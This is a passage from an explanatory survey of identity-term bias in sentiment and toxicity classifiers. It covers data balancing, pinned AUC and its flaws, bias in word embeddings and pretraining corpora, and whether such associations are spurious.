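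The networks' test set had 77,000 template sentences, half of them toxic, with a wide range of identity terms in the same slots. For example, "I am a gay person, ask me anything" is harmless, and "I hate all" followed by any group is toxic.

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless texts that a classifier calls toxic. Ideally it would be the same for every identity term. The false positive equality difference adds up how far each term's rate is from the rate on the whole test set:

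false positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPR(*t*)|, summed over all terms *t*

A value of zero means only that every term has the same rate, so a classifier that called everything toxic would also get zero. The false negative equality difference is the same sum, calculated from the rate at which the classifier misses toxic sentences. Both measures need a cut-off above which a score counts as toxic. The researchers set it for each network at the point where the two error rates were equal on ordinary comments.

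The results also include AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen toxic text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Measure | Original data | Balanced data | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.959 | 0.957 |
| AUC on template sentences | 0.952 | 0.960 | 0.946 |
| Equality difference, false positives | 74.13 | 52.94 | 77.72 |
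| Equality difference, false negatives | 36.73 | 30.73 | 36.91 |
| Equality difference, pinned AUC (explained below) | 6.37 | 4.07 | 6.84 |

Balancing the training data reduced the false positive equality difference by 29% and barely changed the AUC on ordinary comments. The false negative difference also fell, so missed abuse did not become more unevenly spread across the groups, as it could have if the extra harmless examples of "gay" had made the classifier more likely to miss abuse of gay people.

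The totals are probably sums over the ten training runs, because they are too large for a single run, in which about 50 terms could each contribute at most 1. If so, the average term's false positive rate differed from the overall rate by about 15 percentage points before balancing and about 11 afterwards.

### What the control rules out

Adding 4,620 harmless texts balances the terms, but it also makes the dataset bigger, slightly lowers its overall share of toxic labels and brings in a different style of writing. Any of these other changes might have made the network less likely to classify texts as toxic. But the control had all of them, and its false positive difference rose by 5%. The improvement must therefore have come from the identity terms in the balancing texts.

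The control is ambiguous because the balancing texts corrected each term's mix of labels but also gave the network more examples of rare words. Dixon and colleagues think scarcity is part of the problem, because with too few examples the network makes no errors that would force it to use the context. A second control could have separated the two explanations by adding texts about the same groups with the original, skewed mix of labels.

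About 71% of the measured bias remained after the balancing, which is a lot if skewed counts are the whole cause. The kind of text the researchers added probably explains part of this. An encyclopaedia article on gay rights is written very differently from a sentence like "I am gay", so a network that responds to sequences of words can learn that the term is harmless in the article without changing much in how it treats the sentence. The researchers also deliberately added only non-toxic texts, which could do little about uneven false negatives.

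Matching the base rate doesn't guarantee a weight of zero either. In the invented reviews, term B matched it exactly but got a weight of −0.70 because of the other words around it. The measure itself is also hard to bring down to zero, because it covers every term in the test, including those that needed no correction, and counts unusually low false positive rates as departures too. Random differences between terms therefore add to the sum and never cancel out.

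Changing the training method can also reduce the bias, even with the same data. A tutorial from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, rebuilds the network on the same Wikipedia comments. Of the comments that mention sexuality, 37% are toxic, compared with 9.6% in Dixon and colleagues' general test set. Ordinary training gave a false positive rate below 2% overall but a much higher one for comments about sexuality. Retraining with an added requirement that this group's rate stay at or below 2% reduced the rate substantially and accuracy slightly. So the skewed labels lead to the bias only when the training method optimizes for overall accuracy alone.

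### Pinned AUC and its flaw

Many users of toxicity scores sort comments by score and read the worst first, without ever setting a cut-off. Dixon and colleagues devised pinned AUC for this use, because calculating an ordinary AUC for each term can miss the bias entirely.

They illustrate this with an invented classifier that gives higher scores to all comments containing "short", toxic or not, than to comments containing "tall" or "average". Within each group, toxic comments still mostly rank above harmless ones, so all three groups have an AUC of 0.93. Pinned AUC is the AUC of a mixture of the comments that contain a term and an equally large sample from the whole test set. In the mixture for "short", many harmless "short" comments rank above toxic comments about other people. The pinned AUC is 0.79 for "short" and 0.84 for the other two. The equality difference in the results above adds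 up how far each term's pinned AUC is from the AUC on all the template sentences together.

A year later, members of the same team warned against the metric in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019), showing that it is reliable only when every group in the test set has the same share of toxic texts. They deleted half of the harmless "gay" sentences from the template set, which left 66% of the "gay" sentences toxic, and tested the first version of Jigsaw's Perspective classifier on the original and reduced sets. Its pinned AUC for "gay" was 0.87 on the original set and 0.91 on the reduced one.

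Pinned AUC averages over pairs of one toxic and one harmless text. The bias shows up mainly in pairs where the harmless text is about gay people and the toxic one comes from the general sample. Removing half of the harmless "gay" sentences reduces these pairs from 25% to 17% of the total, so errors on them count for less.

Label skew in a test set can therefore make a biased classifier look better than it is. This does not affect the 2018 results, because half of the template sentences were toxic for every term. Real comments are rarely split so evenly. For those, *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), by the same team, replaces pinned AUC with three scores. The first compares toxic and harmless texts about the group, the second compares harmless texts about the group with toxic texts that are not about it, and the third compares toxic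 texts about the group with harmless texts that are not about it. A low value on the second means that the classifier tends to rate harmless mentions of the group as more toxic than real abuse.

Borkan and colleagues also compared Perspective's first version with its sixth on the balanced test set. Pinned AUC rose from 0.87 to 0.96 for "gay" and from 0.85 to 0.98 for "homosexual". Between the two versions, Jigsaw had used both the balancing method and a second mitigation technique, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from balancing.

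### Classifiers without a pretrained language model

Neither experiment used a pretrained language model. The sentiment classifier of Díaz and colleagues learned about "old" only from the tweets, so pretraining could not confound the result, but the experiment also could not test whether pretraining can be a cause.

The toxicity network was a partial exception. Conversation AI's instructions specify GloVe vectors, and the TensorFlow version also uses them. Each vector is a list of numbers for one word, calculated from which words appear near each other in large amounts of unlabelled text. The TensorFlow version keeps the vectors fixed during training. If Dixon and colleagues did the same, balancing the training data could not have changed the vectors, and they may account for some of the bias that remained.

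Díaz and colleagues found that GloVe vectors carry associations with age. They used the vectors to find an "older" and a "younger" counterpart for each of 500 common adjectives. In one set of vectors, "stubborn" became "obstinate" in the older direction and "courageous" in the younger. They put the adjectives into template sentences and ran these through the 15 sentiment tools. Compared with control adjectives, the older counterparts made a positive score 9% less likely and the younger ones made it 9% more likely. Vectors calculated from tweets showed the most bias and those from Wikipedia and newswire text the least. Deleting every tweet that contains "old" does not address the bias carried by words such as "obstinate".

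The researchers warn that their remedy may not work for classifiers that take word order into account. A more basic problem is that a pretrained language model has already processed "old" many times, so removing the word from the task data cannot make it unknown to the model. It would only remove the labelled examples that might have corrected what the model had learned about the word. Rebalancing the data makes more sense for such models, and Ravuru and Srivastava do this for BERT and RoBERTa by trimming the training data until a pattern is equally common with every label.

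## The case that the association comes from pretraining

Unlike a classifier that only counts words, one built on a pretrained model can assign sentiment to a word that never appeared in its labelled data, because the model has already formed a representation of the word from unlabelled text. It may rate "Mexican" as negative even if no labelled example mentions Mexico. On this view, the skew that matters is in the pretraining text, so correcting the labels doesn't address it.

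### Classifiers trained on single words

Word embeddings, such as the GloVe vectors in the toxicity experiment, are the simplest form of pretraining. Words with similar neighbours in the unlabelled text get similar vectors. "Superb" gets a vector close to that of "excellent" because people use the two words in similar sentences. In the same way, if the text often mentions a nationality alongside crime, the vector for that nationality moves closer to the vectors for words about crime. A classifier that takes vectors as input learns one weight for each position in the vector rather than one for each word, so after training it can score any word that has a vector.

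Robyn Speer's July 2017 ConceptNet tutorial, *How to make a racist AI without really trying*, builds a classifier of this kind from popular free components. It uses GloVe word vectors, computed from a crawl of the web, which represent each of 1.9 million words with 300 numbers. The only labelled data was a published list of positive and negative words, with no sentences. The classifier, a logistic regression, labelled 95% of the held-out words correctly. A word's score is the natural logarithm of the classifier's odds that the word is positive, and a sentence's score is the average of its words' scores.

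| Sentence | Score |
|---|---|
| Let's go get Italian food | 2.04 |
| Let's go get Chinese food | 1.41 |
| Let's go get Mexican food | 0.39 |
| My name is Emily | 2.23 |
| My name is Heather | 1.40 |
| My name is Yvette | 0.98 |
| My name is Shaniqua | −0.47 |

Each sentence's score is an average over its words, so it understates the gap between "Italian" and "Mexican". Speer's code splits each food sentence into six items, counting "Let's" as two, and only one item differs between the sentences. A gap of 1.65 between the averages therefore means a gap of about 10 between the two words, roughly the distance from "undecided" (−2.8) to "world-famous" (6.9). Adding 800 neutral words to the training list made little difference.

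Speer also scored 153 first names typical of white, Black, Hispanic and Arab or Muslim people. A name's group accounted for 21% of the variation in the scores. To compare embeddings, Speer used the F-statistic, which divides the variation between groups by the variation within them. It was 13.0 for GloVe and 15.6 for word2vec, which was trained on Google News. It fell to 3.8 for ConceptNet's vectors, which Speer's project adjusts to remove some known prejudices, and accuracy on the held-back words rose to 97%. The word list and training method stayed the same, so the vectors must have caused the change. The adjustment may not explain all of it, though, since ConceptNet's vectors also draw on a curated database of general knowledge.

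Some readers objected that nobody in serious machine learning builds a classifier like this. Speer replied a month later with ConceptNet's *You weren't supposed to actually implement it, Google* (2017).

### Relative negative sentiment bias

Sweeney and Najafian (2019), in *A Transparent Framework for Evaluating Unintended Demographic Bias in Word Embeddings*, turned the same set-up into a measure that covers any number of groups at once. They trained a logistic regression on the same word list and had it predict the probability *f* that each of *t* identity terms is negative. Dividing each probability by the total gives each term's share of the negativity:

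*p*ᵢ = *f*(term *i*) / Σ *f*(term *j*), summed over all *t* terms

If the classifier treated every term alike, each share would be 1/*t*. The relative negative sentiment bias (RNSB) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, between the actual shares and these equal ones:

RNSB = Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*t* × *p*ᵢ)

Suppose a classifier gives three nationalities a 20% chance each of being negative and a fourth a 60% chance. Their shares of the total are 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2, so the RNSB is 0.14. It would be zero if all four probabilities were equal.

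| Terms | GloVe | word2vec | ConceptNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalities | 0.6225 | 0.1945 | 0.0102 |
| Religions | 0.3692 | 0.1026 | 0.0291 |

Assuming natural logarithms, GloVe's score of 0.62 is what would result if 54% of the nationalities shared all the negativity equally and the rest had none. For ConceptNet's vectors, the equivalent figure is 99%. Sweeney and Najafian describe ConceptNet's bias as an order of magnitude lower than that of the other two, which is true except for religion, where word2vec's score is only 3.5 times ConceptNet's.

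The score doesn't measure the overall level of negativity, so a classifier that gave every religion a 90% chance of being negative would get a perfect score of zero. The results also depend on the choice of terms. Speer found word2vec slightly worse than GloVe on first names, while here GloVe is more than three times worse than word2vec on nationalities and religions.

Both demonstrations test the pretraining explanation under favourable conditions, because the labelled data contained no texts about any group that could have corrected the vectors. Language models that classify sentiment from a prompt alone also have no task data, so any association must come from pretraining or from the general training that follows it. The evidence on these models is weaker. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) reports that the label for "The traffic is heavy" changed from negative to neutral when the sentence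 became "She thinks the traffic is heavy", whereas changing "dress" to "Indian dress" had no effect. But "she thinks" turns a complaint into a report of someone's opinion, so "he thinks" might well have had the same effect.

### Counting sentiment in the pretraining text

If the vectors pick up associations from the text, the text should show signs of them. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge and colleagues (2021) looked for these signs in C4, a large collection of cleaned-up web pages that Google used to pretrain its T5 model. They gave UnifiedQA, a version of T5 fine-tuned to answer questions, 294,000 questions that forced a choice between two of 15 ethnicities. One example describes an Arab woman and a Jewish woman who take classes together, then asks which of them is bad at driving. The model associated "Jewish" with positive sentiment 67.1% of the time and "Arab" 37.0%.

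They then collected every paragraph in C4 that contains "Jewish" or "Arab" and counted the positive and negative words around it. With a word list derived from Reddit communities, 73.2% of the sentiment words near "Jewish" were positive, against 65.7% near "Arab". The 7.5-point gap shrank to 2.0 points with VADER's word list and 1.4 with a short list made from the test questions.

The pretraining text leans the same way as the model's answers, but this is weak evidence that the text caused them, and Dodge and colleagues say they haven't shown a causal link. They chose the pair because the model treated the two words so differently and both were easy to search for. With only one pair, the text would lean the same way as the model's answers half the time by chance. Fine-tuning on question-answering data could also have contributed to the model's preference.

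The differences between news sites are larger than those between the two groups. In C4's *New York Times* articles, 74.0% of the sentiment words near "Jewish" and 69.5% of those near "Arab" were positive. In its Al Jazeera articles, the figures were 42.5% and 42.8%. A corpus can therefore have skewed sentiment about a group simply because more of its coverage of that group comes from sites that report on wars.

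Filtering can change the associations as well. C4's creators deleted every page containing any word on a list of "bad" words, and pages mentioning sexual orientation were especially likely to be deleted. Dodge and colleagues read 50 deleted pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be inoffensive or non-sexual. The filter therefore removes much of the ordinary use of these words from a model's training data, along with the pornography.

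Other counts differ on whether the sentiment around racial terms is positive or negative. *The Pile* (2021), which introduced the 800-gigabyte training corpus of that name, scored the words that most often occur with phrases such as "black man" and "white woman". The average was negative for every racial group and lowest for "black", at −0.15. The words most particular to "black" included "unarmed", "criminal" and "scary", which suggests news reports about police and crime. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) scored whole sentences in nine corpora, including the Pile. It found neutral or weakly positive sentiment around most terms for gender, religion and race, but sentences with "black" scored lower in every corpus.

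That uniform result may reflect the scoring tool, TextBlob, more than the corpora. TextBlob scores sentences from a word list, and it gives a neutral sentence −0.5 for containing "blind". If its list also gives "black" a negative score, perhaps because the word can describe moods or weather, every sentence containing "black" loses points regardless of its other words.

Counting named emotions avoids some of this. *Blacks is to Anger as Whites is to Joy?* (2023) uses 735 words for anger, fear, joy and sadness and counts how often each emotion occurs in a sentence with a term for a group. The table gives the share of joy:

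| Corpus | European American | African American | Christian | Muslim | Jewish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 45% | 45% | 52% | 36% | 42% |
| BookCorpus | 44% | 41% | 51% | 45% | 41% |
| WebText (sample) | 44% | 42% | 48% | 25% | 28% |
| C4 (sample) | 63% | 64% | 68% | 44% | 46% |

The pretraining explanation fits the results for religion well. In WebText, which OpenAI collected to train GPT-2, fear made up 36% of the emotion words found with Muslim terms and 17% of those found with Christian terms. The explanation fits the results for race badly, because European Americans and African Americans hardly differ in any of the four corpora. They differ far more in the labelled tweets that the same researchers used for fine-tuning, where joy's share was 34% for European Americans and 13% for African Americans, and anger's was 23% and 52%. These percentages are consistent with counts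 of only 102 and 46, so this large skew is based on few examples.

### Retraining on different text

Changing the pretraining text and training a new model is a much better test than counting, but training BERT once takes more than 500 hours on a graphics processor. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, cut this to about 30 hours by using a small BERT-like model trained on 100 million words. For every sentence with a gendered term, they added a copy with the gender swapped, a method called counterfactual augmentation. This made the corpus 59% bigger, so they also trained a control model on the original text plus an equal number of duplicates of random sentences.

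The balanced text clearly reduced the model's preference for stereotyped sentences over anti-stereotyped ones, while the duplicates reduced it only slightly. So the pretraining text affects what a model associates with gender. The tests did not involve sentiment, though, and Trhlik and colleagues cite earlier work that found only a limited correlation between scores on such tests and bias in practical tasks. Fine-tuning both models on the same labelled reviews and running a substitution test would show whether the difference carries over to sentiment classifiers.

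Some evidence from generated text suggests that the choice of corpus affects sentiment. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) reports that models tended to exaggerate Wikipedia's sentiment patterns for different groups, or to be even more neutral about groups that Wikipedia treats neutrally. Models trained on the paper's own HC4 dataset wrote more neutrally about ethnic groups.

But counts in a corpus don't reliably predict what a particular model has learned. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) compares associations in ClinicalBERT, a model for medical notes, with those in the notes it learned from. Of 32 significant associations between a group and a descriptive word, 21 went in the opposite direction from the notes, including 12 of the 15 that concerned Black patients. If the notes had no influence on direction, 21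 or more would go against them by chance about one time in eighteen.

The paper concludes that the model itself generates most of the bias. A simpler possibility is that an association that contradicts the medical notes is left over from earlier training text. ClinicalBERT's developers started from BERT, which had already learned from books and Wikipedia, and then trained it further on the notes.

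### Sixty-three movie-review classifiers

Jentzsch and Turan (2023), in *Gender Bias in BERT*, tried to separate the effects of pretraining from those of task data in an ordinary sentiment task. They used 50,000 IMDB film reviews, half for training and half for testing, with labels based on the reviewers' star ratings. They fine-tuned seven pretrained models: DistilBERT and the base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT.

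The researchers left the training reviews unchanged, removed the gender terms, or balanced the terms by including each review twice, once with all its gender terms male and once with all of them female. Both copies kept the original label, so "he" and "she" had the same label counts. They used three lists of terms: five pairs of pronouns, 17 pairs that are mostly family words, and 341 pairs that include words such as "actress" and "wizard". The three treatments and three lists give nine conditions for each model and 63 in all. These required only 49 trained classifiers, because the unchanged reviews are the same whichever list is used in testing.

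Jentzsch and Turan made a male and a female version of each of the 25,000 remaining reviews and subtracted the female version's score from the male version's. Scores run from 0 for negative to 1 for positive. The difference was highly significant in 57 of the 63 conditions, with 41 favouring the male version and 16 the female.

The differences in review scores are tiny. In 61 conditions the average was below 0.01, and the largest was 0.0137. With so many reviews, even a difference of 0.0002 could be highly statistically significant. The "old" and "young" sentences differed by 0.067 in the classifier trained on all the tweets. That difference is larger partly because a learned weight moves the score of a single sentence much more than that of a long review. So the association may be stronger than the review figures suggest, but it would rarely change the label of a full review.

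Jentzsch and Turan found that removing or balancing the terms made no considerable difference, while the choice of pretrained model did. They conclude that the bias more likely comes from the pretrained models than from the reviews. Their own figures support a different reading of the balanced condition. Averaged over the seven models and three lists, and leaving out reviews whose score did not change, they come to:

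| Training reviews | Favour male | Favour female | Not significant | Average change, ignoring direction | Average lean towards male |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 18 | 3 | 0 | 0.0059 | 0.0024 |
| Terms removed | 15 | 6 | 0 | 0.0050 | 0.0009 |
| Terms balanced | 9 | 7 | 5 | 0.0049 | 0.0003 |

(One of the nine is only weakly significant and isn't among the 57.)

ALBERT large had by far the biggest biases, which distorts these averages. Without it, the average change is about 0.0045 in every row, and the lean towards male is 0.0009 for unchanged reviews, 0.0012 with the terms removed and 0.0002 with them balanced. Balancing left the classifiers about as sensitive to gendered words but removed most of their preference for one gender. A substitution test counts as evidence of bias only when the differences lean the same way, so this is an improvement, though a small one in absolute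 terms.

The best evidence here for pretraining as a source comes from the classifiers trained on reviews with gendered terms removed. Most of them still favoured the male version, although those terms never appeared in a labelled review. Pretraining could supply the preference, and balanced examples could then correct it where deletion wouldn't. But reviews without "he" and "she" still contain actors' names and plots about wives or soldiers, from which a model could learn to associate gender with sentiment. Balancing also doubled the number of training reviews, which may itself have had an effect.

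The results are also noisy. Removing the pronouns moved BERT large from a bias of 0.0016 towards female to 0.0046 towards male. If removal has no effect, ordinary variation between training runs must be larger than most of the biases in the study.

Jentzsch and Turan also don't report how skewed the labels were across gender terms before balancing. Their appendix shows that "he", "his" and "him" occur about 1.7 times as often as "she", "her" and "hers", but it doesn't split the counts by label. Male pronouns could be more common overall and still appear in positive and negative reviews in equal proportion. In that case balancing had no label skew to remove, and we couldn't infer anything from a null result about datasets that are skewed. The experiment can support the claim that these reviews contributed little, but not that task data in general contributes little.

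Differences between the pretrained models are also limited evidence about the effect of pretraining text, because models trained on the same text can differ. BERT, DistilBERT and ALBERT were all pretrained on the same books and Wikipedia articles, yet with unchanged reviews and the longest list, ALBERT large leaned towards male by 0.0137 and BERT large by 0.0009. Counts in the shared text cannot explain that gap. Comparing the two sources directly requires varying both the pretrained model and the dataset, as *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* (2025) does for Bengali.

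The ALBERT classifiers were also less accurate than the others, labelling 69% to 78% of reviews correctly, compared with 78% to 84%. Across all 63 conditions, lower accuracy went with larger changes in score. Fine-tuned BERT models usually label more than 90% of these reviews correctly, so the classifiers in this study may have learned unusually little from the labelled reviews. If so, the results would overstate the pretrained models' influence in a well-trained classifier.

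## Whether the association is spurious

The association could be accurate, though both explanations so far treat it as a mistake. If people who use the word "gay" in posts and reviews are often describing discrimination, most texts with the word would be negative and the labels would be right. A classifier that lowered its score for texts containing the word would then be using a real pattern in how people write.

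Whether the association is spurious depends on why the counts are skewed. The dataset may overrepresent hostile texts about the group, or the labellers may have judged texts about the group too harshly. If neither happened, the group really does come up more often in negative contexts.

### Collection

Misogynistic posts are rare, so researchers who need thousands of them have to search for them, for example by using insults as keywords. Godoy and Tommasel (2021) argue in *Is My Model Biased?* that selection and skewed sampling often explain why misogyny classifiers react to harmless words such as "woman". Of the 4,000 training tweets in one dataset they examined, 45% are misogynistic, far more than a random sample of Twitter could plausibly contain. Another dataset consists of definitions from Urban Dictionary, a website where users explain slang, sometimes with obvious misogynist intent.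 Misogynistic definitions make up 45% of its training data but account for at least 76% of the uses of "female" and related words.

Over-sampling hostile texts can turn a slight skew into a large one. Suppose 1% of all posts are misogynistic, but 4% of posts containing "women" are, a skew of 3 percentage points. To get equal classes, a collector keeps every misogynistic post and one in 99 of the others, regardless of wording. Now half the dataset is misogynistic, but about 80% of the posts containing "women" are, so the skew is about 30 points.

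That alone would not change the word's weight in naive Bayes. The weight depends on how much more common the word is in misogynistic posts than in the rest, and the word is about four times as common both before and after. The ratio rises only if the collector's choices depend on the word or on something that goes with it. Searching for insults aimed at women raises the ratio because it finds hostile posts about women and misses most of the ordinary ones.

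The counts from Al Jazeera and *The New York Times* suggest that a developer's choice of news sites can skew sentiment data, even if the developer doesn't search for abusive text.

### Labelling

A fair sample can still end up with skewed labels. In *Impact of annotator demographics on sentiment dataset labeling*, more than 1,000 crowdworkers rated the sentiment of multimodal material, which combines media such as speech and images. Their demographics significantly affected their ratings, including their ratings of each medium on its own.

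Harsh raters skew the labels only if they are harsher about some groups than others, or if they label a disproportionate share of the texts that mention certain groups. If they score everything lower and the work is divided evenly, the share of negative labels rises for every term and for the dataset as a whole, so no skew appears.

*NEPSEE* (2026), a dataset of Nepali tweets labelled by two annotators, suggests how much the division of work between annotators could matter. One annotator called 45.0% of the sentences neutral and the other 29.5%. If the first had labelled all the sentences about one group and the second all those about another, the two sets would have differed by about 15 points in their share of neutral labels, even if their content were equally neutral.

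When a model labels the data, a group that people often mention alongside violence could get some of the overly negative scores that Gemma gave to that topic.

Prejudiced annotators can't explain every skew, though. The labels in the age experiment came from the tweet writers' own emoticons, and film reviewers choose their own star ratings. The writers may have been prejudiced themselves, but then the labels correctly reflect what they felt.

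### Usage

The best argument that the labels are correct comes from toxicity data. Bikkanur and Zorian (2019), in *Debiasing Personal Identities in Toxicity Classification*, used 1.8 million comments from Civil Comments, a commenting platform that shut down in 2017 and left an open archive of its public comments. The archive holds what people posted there, so its skew can't have come from collecting comments by searching for insults. By the paper's counts, 16% of the comments that refer to a religion, race, sexual orientation or other identity are toxic, compared with 7% of the rest. Volunteers labelled the comments, so labelling bias may explain some of the gap, but it would have to be severe to explain all of it.

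Sentiment data should have the same pattern for more innocent reasons. "Our landlord threw us out for being gay" is a negative text even if neither the writer nor the labeller is prejudiced against gay people.

On this reading, a classifier should use all available evidence to label an unclear text, including the group's name. This will make it more accurate on data from the same source, as Grunenwald and colleagues found with their planted shortcuts.

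If 70% of texts with "gay" are negative and the classifier labels every unclear one negative, it may be right about 70% of the time, but all its mistakes will be non-negative texts labeled negative. On a forum where gay people discuss gardening, nearly every negative label will be wrong.

The usage reading therefore explains the skew but doesn't justify the association. The landlord sentence is negative because of the eviction. The word "gay" can correlate with negative labels across the dataset without making a particular text negative, which makes the association spurious.

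### Should any single word predict the label?

Gardner and colleagues argue that in language understanding no single word should carry any information about the label, wherever the data came from. They call a task that meets this condition a competency problem. In such a task with two labels, each label has a probability of 50% given any one word.

On one view, every correlation between a single word and a label is an artifact, whether the word is "gay" or "awful", because meaning comes from combinations of words. "Amazing" can appear under a negation, in a metaphor or in a sarcastic remark, so a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone. If most reviews containing "amazing" are positive, that reflects how people happen to use the word in reviews.

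Gardner and colleagues then show that large datasets are bound to contain such artifacts. Their proof uses the model of selective discarding from the worked example of term A, and a very mild bias is enough to illustrate it:

1. Start with a word whose texts divide evenly between the labels, and a collector who discards one in ten of the positive texts that contain it. For every 100 negative texts, 90 positive ones remain, so the expected negative share is 100 / 190, or 52.6%.
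2. In a sample of *n* texts with the word, chance typically moves the observed share by about 50 / √*n* percentage points. That is 5 points for 100 texts and 0.5 points for 10,000.
3. The bias stays at 2.6 points whatever the sample size. Among 100 texts it disappears in the noise, but among 10,000 it is five times the typical chance variation.

The same happens with any discard rate above zero, so the slightest bias becomes statistically significant once the dataset is large enough. In this example, the expected share passes an ordinary 5% test at about 1,000 texts. It passes a test strict enough to cover 28,000 different words, the correction that Gardner and colleagues applied to a natural language inference dataset, at about 9,000. They found a very large number of significant words in that dataset and many fewer in a random 24% of it, as the theorem predicts. (The variance formula in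 the paper has one square too many, but the variance still shrinks as *n* grows, so the conclusion stands.)

A statistically significant correlation may be tiny. The word in this example would get a naive Bayes weight of about 0.1, enough to move a neutral sentence from 50% to 53% negative.

The theorem also cannot identify the cause of a correlation. If people used a word in negative texts 52.6% of the time, and every text had the right label, the result would become significant at the same point. Gardner and colleagues count the way people use words in the source material as a kind of bias, so they rule out by definition the explanation that a correlation reflects real usage. The mathematics is sound, but the claim that every correlation is an artifact depends entirely on the theorem's premise.

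### "Awful", "pizza" and "gay"

For sentiment, the premise is hard to accept. "Awful" expresses a negative judgement in most sentences that contain it, so a classifier that ignored it would be less accurate. Gardner and colleagues concede that using "amazing" is fine when the goal is to label film reviews accurately, and they object only when the goal is to test whether a machine understands language. Most developers of sentiment classifiers want accurate labels, so they need some other reason to let a classifier use "awful" but not "gay".

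*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) gives a toy example. Each sentence has three parts, such as "the pizza", "turned out to be" and "crispy and delicious". The second and third parts determine the sentiment, and the first only names the subject. If reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi, perhaps 80% of the sentences about pizza are positive, and "pizza" is informative about the label. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in any sentence leaves its label unchanged, so the label is invariant to the subject. It is not invariant to the adjective, because replacing "amazing" with "greasy" makes "the pizza was amazing" negative.

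A word can also affect the sentiment without predicting the label by itself. If reviewers wrote "isn't delicious" as often as "is delicious", and did the same with negative adjectives, neither the verb nor the adjective alone would predict the label, but changing either one would still reverse the sentiment.

Even in this tiny language, every word is uninformative only if reviewers like all dishes equally and negate exactly half of their adjectives. Real language would require far more such coincidences, so almost every word fails Gardner and colleagues' test. Eisenstein concludes that identifying the harmful correlations requires knowledge of the task, such as knowing that actors' names don't determine whether a film review is favourable.

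By that standard, the association between "gay" and sentiment is spurious, as it is for "pizza". "My gay neighbour brought us a cake" stays positive if "gay" is replaced with "tall". Both associations can also change with the source of the text. A group of reviewers could easily dislike pizza, but they are much less likely to use "amazing" as a complaint. Similarly, the proportion of texts about gay people that describe discrimination will differ between a news site and a wedding forum, while "awful" means much the same on both.

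Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, put the difference into two probabilities:

necessity = P(the label would change if another fitting word replaced this one | the text has the word and the label)

sufficiency = P(the label would appear if someone added the word | the text has neither the word nor the label)

In the invented reviews, 80 of the 100 that mention term A are negative. If all 80 would stay negative with another term in place of A, A's probability of necessity is zero, regardless of its skew. "Awful" presumably has a high probability of both necessity and sufficiency. "Not" is often necessary, since removing it can reverse a sentence's sentiment, but it is not sufficient, because its effect depends on the words around it.

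Joshi and colleagues define a word's spuriousness as one minus its sufficiency, and admit that this may make every word in a language somewhat spurious. They usefully distinguish irrelevant features, which are neither necessary nor sufficient, from features such as "not", which a model has to use but must not rely on alone. They argue that most spurious features researchers study are like "not".

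Balancing the data affects irrelevant and necessary features differently. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on inference examples in which neither of two features predicted the label. The irrelevant feature was a pair of exclamation marks that they had added. The other was heavy word overlap between the two sentences, which can be necessary, since changing a shared word often changes the answer. For each feature, they trained models on examples either with or without it, then tested them on both. The exclamation marks made little difference, but models trained on high-overlap examples did badly on low-overlap ones. Balanced label counts can therefore be expected to make a classifier treat texts with and without a word alike only if the word is irrelevant.

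Whether an identity term is irrelevant depends on the task. "I hate all vegetables" and "I hate all Muslims" are both negative in sentiment, but only the second is toxic. For sentiment, identity terms are usually close to irrelevant, with exceptions such as "gay" as a schoolyard insult or "old" as a description of bread. For toxicity, a classifier must often use the mention of a group to distinguish an attack on people from a complaint about food, but which group it is should make no difference.

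### Training without comments about identity

This helps explain a result that seems to support keeping the skew. Bikkanur and Zorian fine-tuned one BERT toxicity classifier on a mixture of Civil Comments and another on an equally large set without comments about identity groups. Their overall AUCs were nearly equal, at 0.970 and 0.973. The table gives both classifiers' results on the three AUC scores that Jigsaw's researchers devised for real comments, with the mixed training set first.

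| Group | Toxic against harmless, both about the group | Harmless about the group against toxic about others | Toxic about the group against harmless about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexual | 0.861 → 0.817 | 0.87 → 0.944 | 0.973 → 0.927 |
| Black | 0.866 → 0.837 | 0.85 → 0.913 | 0.977 → 0.955 |
| Muslim | 0.870 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.953 | 0.9745 → 0.938 |
| Female | 0.937 → 0.927 | 0.955 → 0.954 | 0.959 → 0.960 |

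Without the identity comments, the classifier got worse at separating toxic from harmless comments within seven of nine groups, and its performance did not change for Muslims and Jews. Bikkanur and Zorian conclude that a classifier needs biased training data to be accurate.

But the second column improved for seven of the nine groups, in several cases by a lot. Harmless comments about gay, Black and Muslim people ranked above fewer toxic comments about other subjects than before. Removing the comments therefore reduced the error that a spurious association would cause, but it also made the classifier rank abuse of most groups lower.

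Removing the identity comments removes both the skew and every labelled example of abuse of these groups. The experiment shows that a toxicity classifier benefits from the examples, as expected if a group's name is often needed to recognize the abuse, but it can't show that the skew itself helps. Testing that would require a third classifier, trained on identity comments of which only 7% were toxic, the same share as in the other comments.

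Bikkanur and Zorian also attribute some of the missed abuse to a difference in base rates, with 13 harmless comments for each toxic one in the reduced set and 5 in the mixture. The 5 is the ratio for the identity comments alone. Their counts give 11.5 for the mixture as a whole, so the base rates barely differ. (Those counts add up to 1.29 million comments per training set, although the paper puts the size of each at 360,975.)

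A sentiment classifier should lose less from such a removal, because it seldom needs a group's name to tell whether a text is positive.

### How far the labels can serve as truth

Calling a label biased implies there is a right one. The two annotators of *NEPSEE* chose the same label on a five-point scale for only 49.5% of 4,943 sentences. Their labels were within one step of each other for 95.6% of the sentences and had opposite polarities for 2.4%. Most of the disagreement was about whether a sentence was neutral. Of the 1,934 sentences that one annotator called positive, the other called 906 neutral.

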